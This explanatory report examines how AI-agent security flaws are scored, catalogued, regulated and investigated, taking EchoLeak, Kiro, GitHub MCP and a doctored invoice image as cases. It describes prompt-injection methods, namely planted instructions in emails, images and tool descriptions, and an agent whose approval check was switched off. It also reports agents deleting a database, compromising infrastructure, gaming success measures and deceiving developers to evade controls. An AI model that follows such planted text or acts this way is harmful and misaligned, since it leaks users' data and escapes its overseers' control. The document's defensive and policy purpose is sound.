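The US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, scored the same flaw only 7.5, or "high". Its assessors judged that the scope did not change and that the attacker could not alter any data. In its full record, Microsoft also noted that there was no proven exploit code and that a fix was available. CVSS's optional weights for those facts, 0.91 and 0.95, reduce Microsoft's score from 9.3 to 8.1.

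### What the score leaves out

EchoLeak's email might work in one conversation and fail in the next, because a model's output can vary even when its instructions don't. CVSS 3.1 has no metric for how often an attack succeeds. The nearest is attack complexity, which can only be low or high. Changing it from low to high would reduce EchoLeak's score from 9.3 to 7.5, but an assessor could reasonably give the same value to an attack that works in 1 of 100 attempts and one that works in 90. The success rate also depends on which model the product uses, and a vendor can change the model without changing the flawed code.

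The user interaction metric has two values, "none" and "required". Microsoft chose "none" for EchoLeak because the victim did not have to open the email, but the attack still needed the victim to ask Copilot a question. If Microsoft had chosen "required", the score would have been 8.2. The newer CVSS 4.0 has a value called "passive" for attacks that a person triggers during ordinary work, which describes EchoLeak better.

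Permissions make little difference to the published score either. An apprentice's assistant and a bookkeeper's assistant would both get 9.3, although only the bookkeeper's could leak the payroll. CVSS lets an organisation recalculate a score to reflect how much it values the exposed data. To do that well, the building firm would have to know what each employee's assistant can open.

OWASP has proposed a separate scoring system for agents, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It starts with a CVSS score and adds a rating for traits such as autonomy, access to tools, memory and unpredictable behaviour. It could rank an assistant that sends email above one that only drafts it. But the rating for unpredictability doesn't measure how often attacks succeed, and the bookkeeper and the apprentice would still get the same score unless somebody rated their assistants separately.

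OWASP's 2025 draft also averaged the CVSS score with an agent rating out of 10. If an assessor had rated Copilot at 5, EchoLeak's score would have fallen from 9.3 to (9.3 + 5) ÷ 2 = 7.15, so accounting for the agent's risks would have made the vulnerability look less serious.

A reasonable defence of CVSS is that it measures how bad a flaw could be, while other systems estimate how likely an attack is. Speakers at a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026) argued similarly that a CVE record identifies a flaw but doesn't show a company what to fix first. To decide that, companies need to know whether attackers can reach the flaw and whether they are already using it. EchoLeak's CVE record includes an assessment by CISA that nobody was exploiting the flaw.

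### Flaws without a faulty product

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that adversarial prompts and data leakage look like vulnerabilities in a model but don't fit CVE's definition of one, and that CVE numbers should be assigned to the application around the model. Similarly, the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* record that a working group drafting guidance on AI flaws, including prompt injection, told the board that most problems arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves.

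Assigning CVE numbers to language models' general tendency to follow planted instructions would be hard to manage. If the weakness had a single number, it would apply to nearly every product built on a model, and no vendor could close the record by releasing a new version. If each affected product had its own number, there would be hundreds of records for one weakness, and the number of records would mainly reflect how many products researchers had tested.

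A flaw in Kiro Web, Amazon's coding agent, let a remote attacker run commands in a customer's development environment, but only if the agent used one of certain models, such as DeepSeek v3.2 or GLM-5. Amazon's record, as CIRCL shows, is an awkward compromise that attributes the flaw to Kiro and names the models in the description. Amazon filed the flaw under both CWE-1427 and an older entry for command injection. The CVSS 3.1 score is 8.8 whichever model a customer uses. CVSS 4.0 lets an assessor note that an attack depends on particular conditions, and Amazon's score under that version is 7.5.

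EchoLeak and the Kiro flaw both affected services that run on the vendor's own computers. A CVE record normally lists the versions that customers should replace, but EchoLeak's has a dash instead of a version number. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212* (2025) recommends making sure that Copilot is "updated to the version released in May 2025 or later", but customers have no way to do this. EPSS, a statistical model that estimates the chance of attackers exploiting a flaw within 30 days, gave EchoLeak 7.2% on 16 November 2026, 18 months after Microsoft had closed the flaw. That estimate was higher than those for about 94% of flaws.

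A CVE for a hosted service therefore serves mostly as a public record. Earlier CVE Program minutes show the board planning a conference discussion of cloud flaws that need no action from customers. CVE assignment still varies, and of the five browser products that Forever Security hijacked, only Google's and Microsoft's received CVEs for their flaws.

The attack through GitHub's MCP server is harder still to list, because every component worked as its makers intended. A record would have to describe the combination of a public issue, a private repository and a model that acts on text in both. At the CVE Program's forum, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys asked for records that describe how flaws combine. That would help with EchoLeak, whose one-sentence description omits both the email and the relay in Teams. To cover the GitHub attack, CVE would also have to accept chains in which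 no single step is a flaw.

*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) proposes separate but linked records for vulnerabilities and incidents, because one vulnerability can cause many incidents and one incident can involve several vulnerabilities. The scheme also records the model's exact version and where in the supply chain a weakness arose. ETSI, a European standards body, has adopted it as the basis for a reporting standard. Such records could include both GitHub's server and Claude Desktop for the same theft, but someone would still have to decide what to enter as the vulnerability.

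### Microsoft's seven new categories

Companies also publish taxonomies, which sort failures into types without listing products. Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses, published one for agents in April 2025, based largely on interviews, threat modelling and early experience. The June 2026 revision draws on a year of attacks on agents in use and adds seven categories, according to Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*. The reasons in the table's last column are inferences from Microsoft's explanations.

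| New category | What it covers | Likely reason for adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | Plugins, prompt templates or tools that contain planted instructions | New technology |
| MCP and plugin abuse | Poisoned tool descriptions; one server overriding another | New technology |
| Computer-use agent visual attack | Instructions hidden in screens and images | New technology |
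| Inter-agent trust escalation | An agent claims permissions it lacks and a coordinating agent accepts the claim | New technology or new evidence |
| Session context contamination | Material planted early in a session biases later steps | New evidence |
| Capability and architecture disclosure | An agent reveals its tools, its instructions or its rules for requesting approval | New evidence |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that resemble the user's task redirect the agent | A redrawn boundary |

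Microsoft writes that visual attacks on computer-use agents had "no meaningful precedent" in the 2025 version of the taxonomy. The gap was in the taxonomy rather than the research, since Bagdasaryan and colleagues had embedded instructions in images in 2023. Microsoft explains that computer-use agents moved from research into production after the 2025 version.

The new category is defined by the type of product, not the medium. It covers agents that work through a graphical interface, so it includes attacks that use a picture on a screen. The bookkeeper's assistant opened its picture as an email attachment, so that attack fits better under cross-domain prompt injection, which is Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection and has been a category since 2025. A spoken command would not be a visual attack. Even in the revised taxonomy, an analyst couldn't count multimodal injections by totalling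 the incidents in one category.

Microsoft found that cross-domain injection remained the most reliable way into an agent, and that bypassing human approval was the weakness its testers exploited most consistently. The original version of the catalogue included both, so it already covered the most important problems. Microsoft describes how often each attack worked only in words such as "very high frequency", and its own staff carried out the attacks, so the findings can't show how often criminals use these methods.

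### Cisco's merger of injection and jailbreaking

Cisco published its own taxonomy in December 2025, in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade et al., 2025). It divides threats into 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. The report also compares the taxonomy with other frameworks and rates both ATLAS and OWASP "No" for coverage of images, sound and other media. Cisco's was the only framework rated "Yes" on all seven measures, which is unsurprising because Cisco designed the comparison. Eight months later, OWASP extended prompt injection to images, audio and video in its list for LLM applications.

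The original version of Cisco's catalogue treated prompt injection and jailbreaking as separate objectives. The next version, about nine months later, merged them under "Goal Hijacking". Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* explains that five researchers classifying the hardest attacks would probably disagree. Such disagreement also makes software trained on their labels less reliable. Cisco still records the source of the input and the appropriate defences at lower levels of the catalogue, so it can distinguish instructions hidden in a stranger's invoice from a user's own attempt to get forbidden advice.

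Willison would presumably object, since he regards the difference as essential. An application developer can reduce the harm from injection by limiting what the assistant may do, but that does little to stop a user from coaxing out a recipe for a weapon. Cisco would reply that a detector has only the text to work with, which may look the same in both cases. Willison's view is right for designing an assistant, where the developer needs to know who supplied the instruction, but Cisco's is right for training a filter, which requires labels that people apply consistently.

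Cisco used the freed space for a new objective, Agentic Autonomy Failures, which covers agents that, without an outsider's instruction, exceed their authority, drift from their goal or cheat on a measure of success. Cisco places the Replit database deletion under this objective, but would count it as goal hijacking if a poisoned document had caused it.

### Why the categories lag

New technology alone doesn't explain the delay, because Cisco also changed its categories for older attacks. It merged prompt injection and jailbreaking, which researchers had studied since 2022, although neither had changed in a way that forced the merger. New technology could explain much of Microsoft's revision, since few people could attack MCP servers or computer-use agents before companies adopted them.

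Some of the other changes were made after new evidence became available. Agents could already reveal their own tools in 2025, but Microsoft's testers learned how often this made a larger attack possible only by attacking deployed agents. Cisco likewise justifies its autonomy category with events, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Visual attacks are an exception, because Microsoft gave them a category even though no data theft using an image has yet been publicly confirmed.

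The remaining differences between the catalogues come from disagreement about what to classify, which more research won't necessarily resolve. Microsoft separated goal hijacking from the compromise of an agent to distinguish the attacker's aim from the method. Cisco uses "goal hijacking" for a much wider group of attacks that includes jailbreaks. The same attack could therefore count as goal hijacking in Cisco's taxonomy but not in Microsoft's, so adding the two companies' totals would produce a meaningless number.

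All three causes are real, but they call for different remedies. Authors can add a category when a new product appears, and testing can supply missing evidence. Settling a disagreement requires deciding what the categories are for. Two companies' accounts of their own revisions are too little evidence to say which cause matters most across the field.

### The case for broad categories that stay put

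Frequent revision can make labels hard to compare over time. In Cisco's original version, the code OB-002 meant jailbreaking, but it now means an autonomy failure. A company that labelled its logs in the spring and again in the autumn could see an apparent sharp rise in autonomy failures that consisted entirely of jailbreaks labelled under the original version. CVE numbers don't have this problem, because each one always refers to the same flaw.

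MITRE faced a similar difficulty with CWE 5.0, which made major changes to 1,179 entries and altered the format in ways that could break existing software. MITRE released version 4.21 on the same day for organisations that still needed the old format. Small firms and volunteer projects are the least able to keep up with such changes.

Broad categories also remain useful when products change. "Indirect prompt injection" described an attack on Bing Chat in 2023 and describes one on a coding agent now, whereas a category tied to MCP may mean little if another standard replaces MCP. People are also more likely to agree on a broad label. Bieringer and colleagues found that different people using their scheme identified similar topics, but a language model such as ChatGPT was of limited use in tagging incidents. Cisco is more hopeful about current models. It has written a long definition for each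 category and argues that a model can apply every detail, while no human can keep them all in mind.

Broad labels leave out details that a defender needs. From the label "prompt injection", the building firm can't tell whether to check its email filter, limit access to the payroll or block remote images. But those details don't have to be in the category's name. Cisco keeps some of them in lower-level techniques, and CWE 5.0 allows MITRE to state how two related weaknesses differ. A catalogue could keep indirect prompt injection as one permanent category and record separately whether the instruction arrived as text, an image or sound. Analysts could then track the growth of image-based attacks for years, even if computer-use agents fell out of use.

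## What reporting laws cover and what a useful report needs

Most AI reporting laws require a report only after somebody has suffered harm, whereas a flaw can get a CVE number before anyone has exploited it. If today's laws had been in force when Aim Labs found EchoLeak, they would not have required Microsoft to report it to an AI regulator, because no customer is known to have lost data.

### What triggers a duty to report

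The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" in Article 3(49), which Karathanasis (2024), in *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, sets out. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
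- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities in the country where they happened. Providers have at most 15 days after learning of an incident, ten days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The first report may be incomplete.

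"High-risk" is a legal category that covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus delayed the rules it depends on. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the sections that classify systems as high-risk and set their requirements don't apply to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III until 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. It is therefore unclear whether Article 73 requires anyone to report before those dates.

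Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those the Act regards as posing systemic risk, have a separate legal duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models describes how they can do this.

California's SB 53 also applies to developers of the largest models. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) notes that an event counts as a catastrophe only if it kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or destroys property worth over $1 billion. Even the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, counts only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, which can require a report before any harm occurs. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also targets large developers and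 severe harm, and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any organisation that handles personal data, whether or not it uses AI. If an outsider obtains personal data through a security breach, the organisation must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of discovering the breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected.

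### Three versions of the invoice attack

Suppose the building firm is in the EU. In the first version, a researcher sends a doctored invoice to a test account with an invented payroll. In the second, a thief sends one to the firm and the assistant tries to email the payroll, but the mail server blocks the message. In the third, the thief receives the payroll.

| Law or code | Researcher finds the flaw | Mail server blocks the theft | Thief gets the payroll |
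|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No report | No report | Probably no report, because the assistant is unlikely to be high-risk |
| EU code for general-purpose models | No report | No report | Only if the theft counts as a serious incident |
| GDPR | No report | No report, if no outsider saw the data | Report, normally within 72 hours |
| California's SB 53 | No report | No report | No report |
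| New York's RAISE Act | No report | No report | No report |

The two entries for the EU's AI rules in the last column are the least certain. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a lawyer could argue that the theft of payroll data is a serious incident. Gomez and colleagues think developers would struggle to apply that test. A developer would first have to list every relevant obligation, decide what would breach each one, and work out how a breach would show up in its own data.

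Only the GDPR clearly requires a report, and the duty falls on the building firm, not the company that made the assistant. The firm has 72 hours to report after it becomes aware of the breach, but in this case it might never find out.

If the firm did find out, its notification would have to describe the kind of data, roughly how many people it concerned, the likely consequences and the firm's response. It would not have to explain how the assistant was misled, so the authority might not be able to tell the theft from a misdirected email.

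The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry project called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), notes that all 50 US states have their own breach notification laws and that EU financial firms must follow a separate law, DORA.

### Harm or compromise

Pustozerova and colleagues point out that compromising a system does not trigger Article 73 unless it causes harm. They give EchoLeak, ShareLeak, Reprompt and the GitHub Copilot flaw as examples of vulnerabilities that fall outside the article without such harm. An attacker could control an agent for weeks, and its provider would not have to report anything unless one of the four outcomes followed.

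Safety means protecting people from an AI system, while security means protecting the system from attackers. A safety report can start with the injured person and work back to the product. A security report needs to explain how the attacker got in, which is just as useful to know if the attacker stole nothing.

Gomez and colleagues used ten cases to test eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need international attention. One case was Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, whose database had been left exposed. Researchers got into it in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The known harm was modest, but a criminal could have done far more harm with the same access. The case produced an alert only because one criterion covered near misses. As of April 2026, Gomez and colleagues knew of no binding AI rules that required anyone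 to report near misses.

Their best argument for such a requirement is that the assistant's developer may be able to see the planted instruction and the tool calls, but not what the thief does with the payroll. An employee whose bank details are misused sees the harm but doesn't know that an invoice caused it. If the developer has to report only confirmed harm, nobody may ever connect the harm to the invoice, and the developer has little incentive to try.

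An attacker could use one malicious email to steal a few records from each of a thousand firms, and each theft may look minor even if the total loss is large. SB 53's threshold applies to "a single incident", while DORA requires financial firms to combine related incidents that share a root cause.

Aviation shows that compulsory reporting can work without punishing the people who report. Pustozerova and colleagues cite an EU regulation that combines compulsory and voluntary reporting, removes identities from reports and protects the people who make them. But near misses between aircraft are rare and recognisable, whereas an email filter may block planted instructions all day, and one email blocked by a thousand firms could produce a thousand reports of the same attempt. A broad duty would also fall hardest on companies that monitor their agents carefully, since companies that don't monitor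 them would have nothing to report.

The EU has recently been reducing this kind of burden. The Digital Omnibus, European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), states that late standards and slow national preparations made compliance with the AI Act harder than expected.

A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. A developer could be required to report a near miss when a planted instruction has made an agent open private data or attempt a forbidden action, even if a later safeguard stopped it. The blocked payroll email would qualify. If the model had ignored the faint line, the developer would only count the attempt in a monthly total. This rule depends on what the agent did, which the developer can observe, rather than on harm that may happen elsewhere.

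### What investigators need to find the cause

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods that accident investigators use in fields such as aviation. It divides the causes of an agent's failure into three groups.

**System factors** are built into the agent, such as its training, its system prompt and the software around the model. In the invoice attack, one system factor was that the software gave the model a stranger's picture without marking it as untrusted.

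**Contextual factors** belong to the particular job. They include the doctored invoice, the assistant's access to the payroll and its freedom to email anyone.

**Cognitive errors** are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. Ezell and colleagues use the term without assuming that a model thinks like a person. The assistant made such an error when it treated a line in a document as part of its task.

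The possible repairs differ by group. The developer can change the software, the building firm can restrict access to the payroll, and the model's maker can train it differently.

Ezell and colleagues tried their method on EchoLeak and could not complete the diagnosis. Copilot may have misidentified the email's instructions as the user's, or it may have correctly identified them as a stranger's and followed them anyway. Clearer labels might fix the first fault but would do little for the second. To find out which it was, investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, the prompts and outputs at each step, and the model's written reasoning. They would also need a record of how Microsoft's defences changed with the patch. The written reasoning might still mislead them, because it doesn't always match the process that produced the answer.

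Pustozerova and colleagues used input from 23 experts to compile a more detailed list of evidence. It includes messages, reasoning, the origin of outside data, everything the agent read from or wrote to memory, and the chain of people and agents that passed on the task. It also includes whose identity the agent used for each action, which matters when an assistant works with a bookkeeper's permissions.

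The list includes autonomy both as designed and as exercised during the incident, because the two can differ. GitHub Copilot's agent was designed to ask before running commands, but during Rehberger's attack it had switched that check off. A report that gave only the intended setting would have been wrong about the most important fact. Reports also need to separate the tools an agent could use from those it did use, because it may have access to twenty and use three.

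Neither paper's table has a separate entry for images or audio, but an investigator needs the original image and audio files. Extracted text can omit faint type, and a transcript can omit a second voice or a sound that people can't hear. If software shrank an image before the model received it, the investigator also needs the smaller version, because in the Trail of Bits attack the instruction was visible only in that version.

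### A sample report

This report describes the theft at the building firm, with invented details. For each entry, the last column gives the question investigators could not answer without it.

| Field | Entry | Question left open without it |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | "Process the invoice from the timber supplier" | Did the bookkeeper ask for the payroll to be sent? |
| Origin of outside data | Email from an address the firm had never dealt with; one image attached | Who supplied the instruction? |
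| Original image, and the version the model received | Both saved; faint type asks any assistant to email out the payroll | Was there an instruction at all? |
| Tool calls | Opened email, searched shared files, sent one attachment, updated ledger | Which file left, and where did it go? |
| Permissions | Bookkeeper's account; all shared files; email to any address | Why could the assistant open and send the file? |
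| Autonomy as designed | User can require approval for outgoing email | Was there a safeguard to use? |
| Actual autonomy | Approval switched off; nobody saw the message before it left | Did a person approve the theft? |
| Memory | Nothing relevant read; nothing written | Did an earlier attack plant the instruction, or could this one continue? |
| Model and software versions | Exact versions and settings saved | Can anyone repeat the attack? |
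| Reasoning | Model describes the payroll as "required by the invoice" | Did the model misunderstand the source? |
| Outcome | Names, salaries and bank details of 14 employees sent to an outsider | Does the GDPR require a report? |

Leaving out the invoice image would hide the cause of the incident. If the firm saved only the text its software could extract, the file would show an ordinary invoice followed by an unexplained search for the payroll. Investigators might decide that the assistant had made a mistake and tell the bookkeeper to check recipients more carefully, but the next doctored invoice would work just as well.

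In an attack like MemoryTrap, the crucial entry would be memory, and the invoice itself would be innocent.

### The costs of keeping evidence

A complete log of the theft would contain the payroll, because the assistant had read it, and might also contain customers' letters and anything else the bookkeeper had opened that day. The log would then be a second copy of the firm's private data, and a thief who reached it could take that data without misleading the assistant.

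The firm can avoid some of this copying. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest recording a version number for data that doesn't change, so the log could identify the payroll file without reproducing it. That works only if the firm keeps old versions and the agent can't alter them. Their list also includes authentication tokens, which can work like passwords. An investigator usually needs to know which token an agent used, and the log can record that without storing the token itself.

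Deleting logs quickly protects privacy but can destroy evidence before anyone looks for it. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, and longer for violations of its rules. Aim Labs reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025 and published it on 11 June. On that day, a customer with 30 days of logs could have looked back only to 12 May, near the end of the period when the flaw was open.

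The AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, though that rule is among those delayed. Six months would have covered the time between EchoLeak being reported and being made public. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that it may still be too short for attacks that build up gradually. Ezell and colleagues propose that companies keep logs for a short default period and extend it when they open an investigation, with longer storage for risky work such as handling money. This is a sensible compromise, but it helps only if someone becomes suspicious before the default period ends. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing, which may make a full investigation impossible.

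Trade secrets are another reason to withhold evidence. A useful report may describe a company's system prompt, its filters and the software around its model, all of which would help competitors and future attackers. Pustozerova and colleagues raise the possibility of someone attacking a company mainly to force it to disclose such details in a compulsory report. Publishing only totals would reduce the risk, but an attacker could submit false reports and compare the totals before and after to learn about a rival's incident.

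They therefore separate the evidence a company keeps from the report it submits, and favour broad categories over written descriptions. Categories can still be too specific or too vague. "Construction firm, 14 employees, payroll stolen through an image" might identify the firm to anyone in its town, while "data loss, small business" would not help other firms protect themselves. A regulator could receive the first version in confidence and publish the second with a note that the instruction arrived in an image. Ezell and colleagues add that the regulators who receive confidential reports may not have the expertise to investigate, and that outsiders would have no way to check their work.

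*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 specialists and leaders to rank possible improvements in AI security. They ranked sharing information about incidents second for importance but only sixth for cost-effectiveness, behind frameworks and playbooks for responding to incidents, which came third.

### Response playbooks

A playbook is a prepared list of steps for handling a particular kind of incident. CoSAI publishes sample playbooks in a format that software can run. Its prompt injection playbook scans users' messages, retrieved documents and the agent's settings for known attacks. If it finds one in a user's message, it suspends the session for a person to review. It filters or removes suspicious documents, and takes the agent offline if the problem is in the agent's settings. It then alerts the security team and records the incident.

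This would be of limited help to the building firm. The scan looks for known attack templates, so it could miss new wording or an instruction in a picture. Removing the invoice would stop the assistant from reading it again but would not recover the payroll. The sample also has no step for checking whether data has already left. CoSAI's general guidance does call for responders to estimate what data the incident exposed and to consider their legal duties.

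The order of the steps matters because a quick repair can erase evidence of the cause. For agents with memory, CoSAI recommends resetting the memory and deleting the conversation history. This would also delete a poisoned note, so CoSAI tells responders to make forensic copies first. Under its playbook for memory attacks, the security team receives a snapshot, then the suspicious entry is analysed before it is removed. Similarly, under Article 73, a provider investigating a serious incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

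The saved evidence also needs careful handling because it contains the thief's instruction, which an AI assistant could follow if investigators use one to summarise thousands of log entries. CoSAI warns that attackers can target AI tools used for forensic work, and suggests running them in isolation. An assistant that reads the doctored invoice as evidence should not be able to open the payroll or send email.
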